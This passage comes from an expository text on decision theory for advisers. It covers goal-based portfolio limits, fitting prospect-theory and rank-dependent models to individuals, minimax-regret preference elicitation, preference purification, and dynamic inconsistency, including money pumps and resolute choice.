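where variance is the square of the standard deviation and γ measures the client's aversion to risk. Das and colleagues showed that, with normal returns, each feasible limit leads to the same portfolio as some value of γ. The retirement limit corresponds to a γ of 3.80, the education limit to 2.71 and the bequest limit to 0.88. With normal returns, maximizing this formula also maximizes expected utility for a client whose utility function has an exponential curve.

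Keeping separate accounts doesn't waste money either, provided the client can borrow freely. No other portfolio with the same standard deviation has a higher expected return than the three portfolios combined. In the example, the combination corresponds to a γ of about 2.17, so a helper who knew that number could have chosen the same portfolio without the accounts. When Das and colleagues ruled out borrowing in each account, the combined portfolio lost only 0.12 percentage points of expected return compared with the best single portfolio.

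So in these conditions the floors are mainly another way to measure a client's attitude to risk. But the γ that a floor implies depends on which investments are available, whereas a client's attitude to risk presumably doesn't change whenever the market does.

Suppose the client can divide the retirement money between a safe account paying 2 percent and shares with an average return of 6 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent. The same limit allows 42 percent in shares, which implies a γ of 2.4. If the average return on shares rises to 8 percent, the limit allows 45 percent in shares, but a client whose γ is still 2.4 should hold 62 percent. So when the average return on shares rises, a helper who keeps the floor fixed will move much less money into them than one who keeps γ fixed.

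Das and colleagues call the assumption of normal returns a convenience, but without it the method can depart from expected utility. Suppose a client accepts at most a 0.5 percent chance of getting less than $1 million, and otherwise wants the highest average. In Allais's first problem, only A meets this limit. In the second, neither option does, and if the helper then goes by the average, the client gets D. A and D are the Allais choices, which are inconsistent with expected utility.

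Shefrin and Statman also found that the best portfolios in their earlier theory, which combine bonds and lottery tickets, are generally not the ones that mean-variance analysis recommends. The 2010 method avoids much of this difference by leaving out investors who seek risk for its own sake.

### What a floor leaves out

The limit does not depend on how far a portfolio falls below the floor. Suppose a product has a 96 percent chance of gaining 12 percent and a 4 percent chance of losing everything. It passes the retirement limit, and its expected return is 7.5 percent. The helper should therefore prefer it to the portfolio with an average return of 5 percent, even though few people would want their whole pension in such a product.

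This fault is easy to miss when returns are normally distributed, because a portfolio's average and standard deviation then determine how bad its worst results are. Value at risk has the same fault, and the Basel Committee replaced it with expected shortfall. A helper could likewise limit the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases, which is about 11.5 percent for the ordinary portfolio and about 78 percent for the product.

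The method also treats nearly identical options differently when they fall on opposite sides of a limit. A loss of 9.9 percent counts as a success and a loss of 10.1 percent as a failure, though the client would hardly notice the difference. The portfolio with an average return of 6 percent is rejected because its chance of missing the floor is 5.5 percent, just over the 5 percent limit. A client who chose 5 percent because it is a round number might accept 5.5 for the higher return, so the helper should show them the options just outside the limit.

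At the other extreme, the limit may not restrict borrowing at all. With the three investments in the example, the chance of missing any given floor approaches about 33 percent as borrowing grows without bound. If the client would accept a 35 percent chance, the method sets no upper limit on borrowing.

A utility function that is steeper below the floor avoids these faults, as it did for the retired client who needed $40,000 a year. Each dollar of shortfall lowers the score, and small changes in the odds change it only slightly. The helper can still use the client's floor to decide where the slope should change.

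### Whether clients state floors accurately

The strongest argument for planning by goals is that people may understand the questions better. Das and colleagues assume that investors can state a floor and an acceptable chance of missing it more accurately than a number for risk aversion (γ), and more accurately for each goal than for all their savings at once. Both assumptions are plausible, but they did not test either one on clients. They calculated that errors of 10 to 30 percent in γ would cost the equivalent of between 0.025 and 0.44 percentage points of return, depending on the client.

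Mistakes about floors can be just as expensive. If a client will accept at most a 5 percent chance of falling below the retirement account's floor but says 10 percent, the implied γ drops from 3.80 to 2.52. By the same measure, this costs about 0.62 percentage points, more than any of the errors in γ that Das and colleagues considered. Many people would find it hard to say whether they could accept one bad year in ten or only one in twenty.

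Alexander, Baptista and Yan (2017), in *Portfolio selection with mental accounts and estimation risk*, compared goal-based portfolios with mean-variance ones when the helper has to estimate investment returns. In both simulated and real data, the goal-based portfolios notably outperformed the others for a wide range of goals. This is evidence that the method can work with uncertain estimates, but it doesn't show that clients understand their plans or keep to them.

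A fair test would give two groups of clients the same investments but describe them to one group as accounts for named goals and to the other as a single portfolio. Researchers could ask both groups what might go wrong, and see who sells after the market falls. Any difference between the groups would come from the description.

The test should also check whether separate accounts hide the total risk. In the example, the client has agreed to a 5 percent chance of losing more than a tenth of their retirement money, but the chance of losing more than a tenth of all their savings is 12 percent. A helper should show clients both figures.

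The 2010 method ignores risks that clients face outside their investments. *Portfolio selection with mental accounts and background risk* (Baptista, 2012) extends the method to include them. For example, a client who works for a bank may lose their job just as bank shares fall, so a floor for the portfolio alone might not protect the money they need to live on.

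## Fitting a model to one person

A client who plans by goals has to state only two numbers for each goal. The other criteria require the client's utilities, and most require other inputs too.

| Criterion | What the helper needs besides utilities |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | Nothing |
| Disappointment aversion | One number, for the extra weight on disappointing outcomes |
| Rank-dependent utility | The function w, usually described by one or two numbers |
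| Regret theory | The function Q (one number if it is a power, such as a cube), and how the options' outcomes are linked |
| Prospect theory | A reference point, loss aversion, and one or two numbers each for w+ and w− |
| Weighted utility | A weight for every outcome except one, since only the ratios between weights matter |

Each extra number allows a closer fit to the person, but the helper has to work it out from the person's answers. A choice between two gambles has only two possible answers, so at best it halves the range of possible values for a number. If w(p) = p^a in rank-dependent utility and a is between 0.5 and 3, five well-chosen questions can narrow the range to a width of less than 0.1. *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models* (Scheibehenne and Pachur, 2014) uses a version of prospect theory with seven numbers per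 person: one for the curve of the utility function, one for loss aversion, two for each weighting function, and one for how reliably the person picks the option with the higher score. At five questions each, the helper would need 35, even if the person never made a mistake.

People sometimes make mistakes or change their minds. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, Stott describes a 1951 participant who could risk 5 cents on a bet with a 33 percent chance of winning. The participant always refused when the prize was 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. For some prizes in between, the participant accepted only part of the time. Stott also lists eight experiments in which people answered the same questions twice. On average they reversed between 12 and 33 percent of their choices.

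### When several models fit the same answers

Asking more questions doesn't help if they are the wrong kind. Suppose the utility of x dollars is x^b, and w(p) = p^a. The sure amount that is as good as a chance p of x, otherwise nothing, is then

x × p^(a/b),

so the answer depends only on the ratio of a to b. The client who thinks an even chance of $100 is worth $25 has a ratio of 2, which is why that answer fits either square-root utility or squared probabilities. A hundred more questions about gambles with a single prize would not tell the helper which is right. One question about a gamble with two prizes would, because an even chance of $100 or $36 is worth $64 in the first case and $52 in the second.

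Stott chose 90 questions from 1,889 candidates partly to keep trade-offs of this kind small. *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* uses prospect theory as an example to show that some parameter values are easier to recover than others, depending on the experiment's design.

Which model is right may not matter for predicting the client's next choice, but it matters for advice about choices without risk, as it did for the two coffee drinkers. If every hour of work is equally unpleasant, a client with square-root utility would work up to twice as long for $400 as for $100, while a client who values every dollar equally would work up to four times as long.

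### Fitting models to real people

Glöckner and Pachur (2012), in *Cognitive models of risky choice*, asked whether the differences between people in a fitted model's parameters are stable enough to be useful. Their 64 participants chose one gamble from each of 138 pairs, then did the same a week later with a partly new set. They found that all of prospect theory's parameters correlated across the two sessions, especially in a simple version of the theory. The theory also predicted people's choices better when it was fitted to each person than when it used the same parameter values for everyone.

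This is good evidence for fitting a model to the individual, but it doesn't show that prospect theory beats expected utility, because none of the competing models had a utility function fitted to the person. The competitors were prospect theory with fixed parameters, several rules of thumb, and expected value, which averages the money. A fairer test would fit the curve of the person's utility function first, then check whether weighting probabilities still helps.

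Stott's experiment comes closer to that test. He combined eight utility functions, eight weighting functions and four models of how people make mistakes, and fitted all 256 combinations to each of 96 people. He then ranked the combinations by how well they fit each person, with a penalty for extra parameters. Those that left probabilities unweighted, and so amounted to expected utility, had an average rank of 148. Five common weighting functions had average ranks between 106 and 124. The most flexible approach, which gave every probability its own weight, had the worst average rank, 158.

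The best single combination used a power function for utility and a weighting function proposed by the economist Drazen Prelec,

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^r),

which has only one parameter and leaves probabilities unchanged when r = 1. The median value of r was 0.94, so the typical participant treated a 10 percent chance as about 11 percent. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 figures it would count as 19 percent. The prizes in Stott's questions ran up to £40,000 but the most anyone could actually win was £5, which may have affected how people answered. Even so, a helper who corrected these students' answers with the 1992 figures would have been removing a distortion that most of them hardly showed.

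The 1992 figure for loss aversion, 2.25, may also be too high for many people. In Scheibehenne and Pachur's reanalysis of the retest data, the median was 1.12 in the first session and 1.20 in the second. For the patient who asked for a 0.90 chance of full health, using 1.2 with the same weights raises the corrected utility of the illness from 0.65 to 0.78.

Harrison and Swarthout used real money and real losses to compare prospect theory with expected utility, rank-dependent utility, Yaari's dual theory and disappointment aversion. Most of their participants seem to have combined a loss with the money they had received to cover it. If so, they saw no net loss, and loss aversion could not affect their choices. Harrison and Swarthout concluded that rank-dependent utility was the best single description of people's choices, both individually and as a group.

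A model that weights probabilities usually describes a person's choices somewhat better than expected utility does, and one parameter is enough for most of the improvement. But describing past choices better doesn't show that the model predicts new ones better. In 1994, after asking 80 people the same 100 questions twice, John Hey and Chris Orme suggested that expected utility plus random error described behaviour reasonably well, and that economists might do better to study the error than to invent more alternatives.

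Researchers disagree about how simple the fitted model should be. Stott preferred simple functions because they are less likely to stand in for one another. *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical Bayesian methods* objects that researchers often restrict prospect theory with little or no justification, and that even the most general versions in common use are highly restrictive. With 20 answers from one client, a helper has little choice but to keep the model simple. To help a patient or an investor, Stott advises asking about a variety of relevant risks, fitting several of the better models, and combining their forecasts.

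### Borrowing information from other people

A helper who has only a few answers from a client can supplement them with other people's answers. The helper estimates how a parameter varies across a population, then chooses a value for the client between the population average and the value that best fits the client's own answers. The less precise the client's answers, the closer this value is to the average.

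Suppose the average exponent in w(p) = p^a is 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across people. A client's answers suggest an exponent of 3, with a standard error of 1. If both distributions are normal, the client's figure gets a weight of 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2, so the combined estimate is 1.2 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 1.56. If the client values every dollar equally, this raises the estimated value of an even chance of $100 from $12.50 to about $34. If further answers cut the standard error to 0.25 and the client's figure stayed at 3, the weight would rise to 0.8 and the estimated value would fall to about $16.

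*Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Murphy and ten Brincke, 2018) applied a method of this kind to prospect theory. Several sets of parameters often fit a person's choices almost equally well, and information about the population can be used to choose among them. Murphy and ten Brincke reported that this made individual estimates significantly more reliable.

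Scheibehenne and Pachur had more mixed results. Pooling brought each person's estimates from the two sessions closer in absolute terms, but it did not generally raise the correlation between sessions. For one parameter in a rival to prospect theory, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.29. Some people had extreme values in both sessions, so pooling had removed differences that were probably real. Pooled and separate estimates from the first session predicted choices in the second equally well, with an average difference of less than half a percentage point.

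A very cautious client may therefore get advice meant for someone more typical, especially if the helper stops asking questions early. But pooling can also greatly reduce the number of questions a client has to answer. *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences* (Gao, Harrison and Tchernis, 2023) used pooling to judge whether people's insurance purchases had been good for them. It found that pooling changed some of the evaluations and still worked reliably when each person answered far fewer questions.

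### Asking only what the decision requires

The helper may be able to recommend an option long before the parameters are precise. The patient's illness, for example, has a utility of 0.65 with the prospect-theory correction and 0.90 without it. If the helper knows only that the true utility lies in that range, and the operation has a 0.80 chance of full health, operating could be worse than declining by at most 0.10, and declining could be worse than operating by at most 0.15. A helper who wants to limit the worst-case loss should therefore recommend the operation. If the chance of success were 0.75, the largest possible loss would be 0.15 from operating and 0.10 from declining, so the helper should advise against the operation.

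This rule is called minimax regret, where "regret" means the shortfall from the best option, not a feeling. Savage discussed the rule in the 1950s, and the computer scientist Craig Boutilier and his colleagues later applied it to cases where the helper doesn't know the person's utility function.

Perny, Viappiani and Boukhatem (2016), in *Incremental Preference Elicitation for Decision Making Under Risk with the Rank-Dependent Utility*, adapted the rule to an unknown weighting function. Their method starts from utilities that the helper already knows and then repeats five steps:

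1. Keep every weighting function that is consistent with the person's answers so far.
2. For each option, find the most by which any other option could beat it under one of those functions.
3. Provisionally recommend the option for which this worst-case shortfall is smallest.
4. If the shortfall is still too large, ask the person to choose between that option and the rival that could beat it by the most.
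5. Discard the functions that don't fit the answer, remove the option the person rejected, and go back to step 2.

The question in step 4 is a rule of thumb. It usually reduces the shortfall quickly, but another question might reduce it more.

Here is a small example. A client values every dollar equally and weights probabilities by p^a, where a could be anything from 1 (no extra caution) to 3 (a great deal). There are three options:

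| Option | Score if a = 1 | Score if a = 3 | Worst-case shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36,000 for certain | $36,000 | $36,000 | $24,000 |
| 80% chance of $60,000 | $48,000 | $30,720 | $12,000 |
| 50% chance of $120,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 | $21,000 |

The second option has the smallest worst-case shortfall, and the third is the option that could beat it by $12,000, so the helper asks the client to choose between those two. If the client prefers the 50 percent chance, a must be below 1.47. That option is then also better than the sure $36,000, so the helper can recommend it after one question.

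If the client prefers the 80 percent chance, a is between 1.47 and 3. The only other option that could still be better is the sure $36,000, by up to $5,280. The helper might stop there if that difference seems small enough, or ask the client to choose between the two. If the client again prefers the 80 percent chance, a is below 2.29. The helper still doesn't know the exact value of a, but the recommendation is the same for any value between 1.47 and 2.29.

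With three options, this amounts to asking the client which one they like best. The method is more valuable when there are too many options to go through. Perny and colleagues tested it on sets of 1,000 gambles, with a computer program giving the answers, and it found the best gamble after about 10 questions, or 15 at most. Stopping early cut the number of questions by at least a third with little loss. They built w from five fixed curves, each multiplied by an unknown number, instead of assuming a particular formula. Each answer then puts a linear limit on the five numbers, so a computer can find the worst case quickly.

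If the options are too complicated to compare directly, the helper can ask simpler questions, such as whether the person would rather have $400 or a 60 percent chance of $1,000. If the utility of $1,000 is 1 and the utility of $0 is 0, the answer shows whether w(0.6) is above or below the utility of $400.

The helper also needs a way to find the utilities that doesn't depend on w. Perny and colleagues use one that Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe devised in 1996. Suppose one coin toss pays $1,100 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays $1,000 on heads and a smaller amount on tails. The client says the two are equally good if that amount is $150. The helper then raises the first toss's payment on tails from nothing to $150, and the client says the second must now pay $350 on tails to be equally good. Both times, the extra money on tails in the second toss makes up for getting $100 less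 on heads, at the same odds. So going from nothing to $150 is worth as much to the client as going from $150 to $350, however they weight a 50 percent chance. Each question builds on the previous answer, so an early mistake affects all the later answers.

Slips are a serious problem for the five steps too, because the simulated client never made any. If real people reverse a quarter of their choices when asked again, and every answer is equally likely to be a slip, each answer has about a 15 percent chance of being wrong. Ten answers would then include at least one slip about 80 percent of the time. A slip between two nearly equal options does little harm by itself, but the method also discards every weighting function inconsistent with that answer, possibly including the right one. A safer version would treat those functions as less likely without ruling them out, and repeat any question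 on which the recommendation depends. Gao and colleagues use Bayesian methods that are suited to this, and list adaptive questioning among the applications.

Perny and colleagues use the person's weighting function to rank the options. They contrast this with earlier work by Hines and Larson, who also allowed for distorted answers but recommended options by expected utility. A helper has to choose between these two methods before asking the first question, because the person's answers will not determine which one to use.

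### Learning from behaviour

A program can also try to infer what its user wants from what the user does, but its conclusions depend on how it assumes people choose. Take the buyers who pay $90 for a warranty on a $400 television with a 7 percent risk of breaking. A program that assumes its user knows the odds, values every dollar equally and maximizes expected utility will infer that avoiding a breakdown is worth at least 90 / 0.07, or about $1,286, to the user. It might then spend $1,000 of the user's money to keep the television working. If the user instead thinks that a quarter of televisions break, $90 is a reasonable price for avoiding a $400 loss, and the program should tell the user the real odds.

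In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that you can't tell from behaviour alone which explanation is right. They divided a person into a set of wants and a "planner", the process that turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions, and any set of wants could produce them given some planner. The warranty buyer could be perfectly rational and want what they chose. They could also be perfectly irrational and always choose the opposite of what they want, or they could want nothing and act out of habit.

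Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out these absurd ones either, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the wants and the planner. Any correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. Each absurd explanation is just that description plus a short instruction, such as "do whatever scores highest", so it is about as short as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the sensible explanation, with ordinary wants and mistakes, is probably longer.

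To get further, the observer has to assume something about the person's errors that watching them can't confirm. One approach is to assume a particular kind of error. In 2016 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman wrote a program that allowed for temptation and false beliefs. If someone sets out for a vegetarian café and stops at a doughnut shop on the way, such a program can infer that they wanted to eat healthily and gave in to temptation, rather than that they just prefer doughnuts.

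Another approach is to measure people's errors in a task where their goal is known, such as a game with cash prizes, and assume that they make the same errors elsewhere. A third is to trust what people say after they have had a chance to reconsider. Any of these assumptions may be wrong about a particular person, but the person can help check the third.

### Whether there are true preferences to find

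All of these methods assume that the person has preferences that their errors hide. In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden challenged this assumption. They called trying to remove the errors "preference purification", and criticised, among others, the 2001 proposal to correct patients' answers with prospect theory. They argued that economists who purify preferences picture each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, but don't explain psychologically how the inner agent forms its preferences.

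In one of their examples, a man in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. He knows what both are and what they will do to him, so it is hard to say which choice is the mistake. Even with unlimited attention and perfect reasoning, he might still want whatever is in front of him more. Similarly, a patient who dreads giving up their present health might still dread it after correcting every mistake about the odds. In that case, the corrected utility of 0.65 would not be the patient's own.

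The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that purifying preferences doesn't require belief in an inner rational agent. A helper can recognise that someone has misread a probability, and ask what they would choose if they read it correctly, without supposing that the person has a complete and consistent set of underlying preferences. This seems right for mistakes the person would admit to, but it helps less with loss aversion, which many people would not regard as a mistake.

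Benjamin and colleagues' experiment also provides some evidence against the objection. The students removed most of the conflicts in their answers, which suggests that they had fairly definite preferences to converge on. But they might have formed those preferences during the experiment, and one kind of conflict persisted, as Infante and his co-authors would expect.

Harrison and Ng's approach to insurance avoids part of the objection because they accept a person's weighting of probabilities instead of removing it. They still have to assume that choices between gambles reveal the person's real attitude to risk, and that insurance choices may not. Someone who is cautious about their house but relaxed about laboratory bets might reject that assumption, so a helper should ask before relying on it.

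Sugden argues that economists should give people more opportunities to choose and stop trying to work out what they would choose if they were rational. That policy is reasonable when the person can choose, but a doctor treating an unconscious patient can't follow it. If the patient's earlier answers conflict, the doctor has to judge which question the patient understood better and which was closer to the current decision.

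## Keeping advice consistent over several decisions

A person can also give conflicting answers to the same question at different times, even if they understood it both times and their tastes haven't changed. If their decision criterion violates the independence axiom, learning how an earlier risk turned out can alone reverse a preference. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency, and it complicates advising a client who has one decision to make now and another later.

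### A plan the person won't want to follow

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* recounts how the decision analyst Howard Raiffa turned Allais's problems into a two-stage story in 1968. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and at 9:00 a person draws one. An orange ball pays a fixed prize. After a white ball, the person chooses at 9:05 between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing. At 8:55, before the draw, they have to say which they would choose.

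If an orange ball pays $1 million, planning to take the sure million is equivalent to choosing option A, and planning to take the gamble is equivalent to choosing B. If an orange ball pays nothing, the same plans are equivalent to C and D. Raiffa asked whether the choice should depend on the prize for an orange ball, and whether it should differ between 8:55 and 9:05. Anyone who answers no to both questions can't make the Allais choices.

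Suppose an orange ball pays $1 million, and the person uses rank-dependent utility with squared probabilities and square-root utility. The two options score as follows:

| Time | Sure million | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 8:55, before the draw | 1 | 0.992 |
| 9:05, after a white ball | 1 | 1.85 |

At 8:55 the person plans to take the million, because the gamble offers only a 10 percent chance of $5 million, which squaring reduces to 1 percent. At 9:05, when it is time to choose, the person prefers the gamble, because the chance is now 91 percent, which squaring reduces only to 83 percent.

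Someone who preferred the sure million at 9:05 would have the opposite problem when an orange ball pays nothing, because they would plan to gamble and then take the million. Lotito shows that a person who makes the Allais choices and looks only at what can still happen must change their mind in one of the two versions of the story.

At 8:55, a score of 0.992 is as good as about $985,000 for certain. The person would therefore pay up to about $15,000 to have someone hold them to the sure million, or to make a final decision at 8:55 instead of waiting to see the ball. This is odd because a person who waits can still do whatever they had planned, so waiting normally can't hurt.

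### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A naive person does whatever looks best at each moment. They plan to take the million, but after drawing a white ball they gamble instead. Judged at 8:55, this leaves them about $15,000 worse off than the plan they wanted. A helper who reapplies the same criterion at every meeting is naive in this sense. The method is easy, but the helper gives the client a plan and later advises abandoning it, even though the plan allowed for everything that happened.

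A sophisticated person forecasts what they will do later and considers only the plans they will carry out. They know they would gamble at 9:05, so they pay to be bound if the price is below $15,000, and otherwise accept that they will gamble. Planning this way can lead them to pick a dominated plan, meaning that another available plan would have paid more whatever happened. Suppose that at 8:55 someone offers them $990,000 to leave the game. They should accept by their own criterion, since leaving scores 0.995, the square root of 0.99, and staying scores 0.992. But if they stayed and took the million, they would have $10,000 more whichever ball they drew. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray 2013, first presented in 1998) gives a similar example in which a sophisticated person picks a dominated plan.

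A resolute person makes the best plan at the start and sticks to it. They turn down the $990,000, draw a white ball and take the million, without paying anyone to hold them to the plan. Their plan is never dominated. The drawback is that at 9:05 they have to take $1 million instead of a gamble they then consider as good as $3.4 million.

The philosopher Edward McClennen, who proposed resolute choice, argued that people can choose resolutely when both the earlier and the later self gain by cooperating. Both gain if the alternative was to leave with $990,000, because the later self gets $10,000 more by cooperating. If nobody offers the person that alternative, only the earlier self gains. The later self gives up about $2.4 million, by the person's own valuation, to satisfy a preference that was worth $15,000 ten minutes before.

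Some helpers can bind the person: a trustee can refuse to release money, and a program can carry out its first instructions and ignore later ones. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, uses the story of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks. Binding made sense for him because the song would distort his judgment, but nothing distorts the person's judgment at 9:05. They apply the criterion they have always had to a choice they fully understand, so a helper should not assume that the earlier preference is the real one. Before binding anyone, the helper should show them both the $15,000 and the $2.4 million.

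A helper who can't bind the person to a plan has to forecast what they will do. In the few experiments that Etchart-Vincent reviews, people mostly ignored past risks when choosing and systematically departed from consistent plans, so relying on resolve would be unwise. The helper can usually recommend the best plan that the person will follow. But if that plan means something like leaving with $990,000, the helper should point out the better plan and ask whether the person could stick to it. A simple rule might help them. According to the psychiatrist George Ainslie, whose work Etchart-Vincent describes, people keep private rules partly because each exception makes the next one easier.

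### The money-pump argument

Dynamic inconsistency is the basis of a well-known argument for the independence axiom. Suppose a switch determines whether the person gets the gamble or the sure million if they draw a white ball, and it starts at the gamble. Before the draw, they pay a cent to set it to the sure million. After drawing a white ball, they pay another cent to set it back. They have spent two cents to get the same gamble they would have had by leaving the switch alone. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online introduction to expected utility, gives this example with slightly different gambles and concludes that anyone whose choices don't fit expected utility must be following a dominated strategy.

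This conclusion is too strong, because only the naive person pays twice. A sophisticated person doesn't pay the first cent, because they know they would later flip the switch back, and a resolute person pays only the first. The pump also stops after two payments unless someone sets up another draw, whereas a person with circular preferences could keep paying for the same swaps.

Etchart-Vincent adds that competing dealers would drive the price of such trades close to zero, and that people would notice what was happening and stop. That may be true of trades offered by swindlers, but a person can also lose money this way when no swindler is involved. For example, a client loses two fees if they pay one to move their savings into bonds and another to move them back after news they knew might come. An adviser who earns a commission on each change has little reason to prevent this.

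The economist Peter Hammond gave a more general argument in 1988. In Etchart-Vincent's presentation, the person meets all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions except perhaps independence, treats a two-stage gamble as equivalent to a one-stage gamble with the same final chances, and chooses by looking only at what can still happen. Their choices are then guaranteed to match their plans only if they also satisfy independence. So someone who rejects independence has to give up something else. Naive and sophisticated people give up carrying out the plan they consider best at the start, and resolute people give up looking only at what can still happen.

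The last option is to value a two-stage gamble one stage at a time. At 8:55 the person would score the later gamble at 1.85, as they will at 9:05, and treat the 11 percent chance of a white ball as an 11 percent chance of a prize with that utility. The plan to gamble then scores 1 + 0.11² × 0.85 = 1.010, so they plan to gamble and follow through. But the same final chances scored 0.992 when the person treated them as a single draw. A helper could therefore change the recommendation by describing a gamble in one step instead of two.

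*Dynamic choice and nonexpected utility* examines people who insist that their choices match their plans, consider only what can still happen, and use the same kind of model throughout. If that model is rank-dependent utility or a theory that satisfies betweenness, they can depart from expected utility only in the first or the last stage of a problem. Such a limited departure is little use to an adviser who sees a client every year for decades.

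### Whether past risks still count

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) replied to the money-pump argument by rejecting the idea that people should consider only what can still happen. Lotito quotes his view that a risk already taken is gone in the sense of "consumed" but is still relevant. At 9:05, Machina's person still counts the 89 percent chance they had of drawing an orange ball. They compare the whole of A with the whole of B, find that A is still ahead by 1 to 0.992, and take the million as planned. Unlike McClennen's resolute person, they don't need willpower, because they still prefer the plan.

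Machina's example of the mother with one treat shows why this can be reasonable. She tosses a coin, and the child who loses asks her to toss it again. If she considered only what could still happen, she would have to agree, since she still prefers a coin toss to giving the treat to the winner. She refuses because the loser has already had a fair chance.

It is harder to say what the 89 percent chance did for someone who drew a white ball. Suppose another client with the same savings and tastes has never seen the urn, but gets the same choice between $1 million and the gamble. On Machina's view, the helper should advise the first client to take the million and the second to gamble. The helper would also need a record of the risks each client had faced before coming to the helper. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar objection about saving lives. If several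 plans offer different chances of saving different numbers of people, it seems doubtful that the best plan at 12:01 could depend on what someone could have chosen at 11:59.

One answer is that the guarantee was valuable while it lasted. Arbital accepts that people may value feeling certain, but argues that a minute of this feeling is not worth giving up a chance of $5 million. The argument is weaker when the wait is long. Someone who spends ten years knowing that their pension is safe has gained something from the guarantee. But they have already "consumed" that benefit by the time they choose, and keeping to the plan can't add to it. The benefit is therefore a better reason to let people bind themselves at the start than to tell them afterwards that the old risk should still matter.

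Past possibilities can also matter because people prepared for them. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, another LessWrong post, observes that an economy can violate independence for this reason. Someone who cares a lot about a possible event spends money preparing for it, and has less influence if it doesn't happen. Similarly, one member of a couple might spend their share of the savings on flood protection for the house, and then have less than the other to spend in a dry year. But the helper can see this from how much money each of them has now, without considering a flood that didn't happen.

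With an individual client, the helper can ask Raiffa's two questions and then ask whether the client would choose differently if offered the same choice today, with no history. If the client says yes and can explain what the history changed, the helper should include that in the description of the outcomes. If the client can't name anything it changed, the helper should probably consider only what can still happen.

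### Working out a plan

Under expected utility, a helper can plan backwards by settling the last choice first, replacing it with the score of its best option, and repeating this for the choice before it. This works because the best option at each choice doesn't depend on what might have happened elsewhere. If the helper does the same with rank-dependent utility, they get the sophisticated plan, which may be dominated.

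To find the plan that scores highest at the start, the helper may have to compare complete plans. Suppose a client chooses between two options, sees one of two results, and chooses again, making five choices in all. Planning backwards takes 341 comparisons, but there are more than 2.1 billion complete plans. *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees* (2012) reports that finding the best plan is NP-hard for the general family of criteria that includes rank-dependent utility. It remains NP-hard for rank-dependent utility alone, so no known method is sure to stay fast as the problem grows. According to *Computing rank dependent utility in graphical models for sequential decision problems*, which offers new algorithms, this difficulty has considerably slowed the practical use of rank-dependent utility.

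Jaffray's solution is to settle for a plan that is not dominated:

1. Choose several sets of probabilities for the events, and for each set find the plan with the highest expected gain by working backwards. None of these plans is dominated.
2. Discard every choice that doesn't appear in at least one of them.
3. Work backwards through what is left, ranking the possibilities by the client's real criterion, but keep only continuations that belong to one of the plans from step 1.

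The first two steps are enough to protect the client from money pumps and from paying to avoid information. In the urn example, they remove the option of leaving with $990,000. But Jaffray shows that a client who then chooses freely at each step can still combine parts of different good plans into a dominated one. The third step prevents this if the client will sometimes follow an earlier recommendation they no longer think best. Jaffray continued this work with Thomas Nielsen. Etchart-Vincent explains that in their approach, the client's preferences don't depend on the past although the client's behaviour does, so the helper can still plan backwards.

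*Sequential Decision Making with Rank Dependent Utility* (Jeantet, Perny and Spanjaard, 2021) accounts for both how good a plan looks at the start and how tempted the person will be to abandon it. It uses minimax regret to balance the two and gives a search procedure for finding the best compromise. In the urn example, planning to take the million has no shortfall at the start but creates a temptation of 0.85 at 9:05. Planning to gamble has a shortfall of 0.008 at the start and creates no temptation. A helper who wanted to minimize the larger of a plan's two shortfalls would recommend the gamble, which seems right for a client who can't be bound and may not be resolute.

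### Gamblers who don't stop

Prospect theory has a more dramatic problem with plans. Suppose a casino offers fair $1 bets, and a visitor plans to stop when they are $1 behind or $99 ahead, which gives them a 1 percent chance of winning $99. If they value every dollar equally and have Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 probability weights and loss aversion, they treat that chance as about 5.5 percent. The plan is worth about 0.055 × 99 − 2.25 × 0.945 × 1 = $3.3 to them, so they start to play.

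If they lose the dollar and then measure gains and losses from what they have left, the same plan looks as good as it did before. If they get ahead, they will want to continue with another long shot that risks only a small loss. They never plan to lose more than a dollar, but they play until they run out of money or the casino closes.

In 2015 the economists Sebastian Ebert and Philipp Strack proved that a naive person who follows prospect theory, and has a rich enough choice of gambles, will never stop gambling. They considered this prediction unrealistic, since most gamblers do stop. So a helper who uses prospect theory to forecast a client's behaviour over time should probably allow for the chance that the client will foresee the problem of not stopping, get tired, or stick to a limit.

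A program that used prospect theory and made a new plan after each bet would behave like this. So would one that used rank-dependent utility for a risk-inclined user who raises probabilities to the power of 0.7, since that user would value the casino plan at about $3. A limit on total losses that the program can't change would protect the user in both cases. A program that squared probabilities would avoid the problem because it would refuse every fair bet.

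### When repeated risks bring the models together

In 1963 Paul Samuelson wrote about a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept 100 such bets. The table shows how someone who squares probabilities and values every dollar equally should score packages of independent bets like this one.

| Number of tosses | Score of the package | Score per toss |
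|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$25 | −$25 |
| 3 | $9 | $3 |
| 10 | $236 | $24 |
| 100 | $4,155 | $42 |
| 1,000 | $47,324 | $47 |

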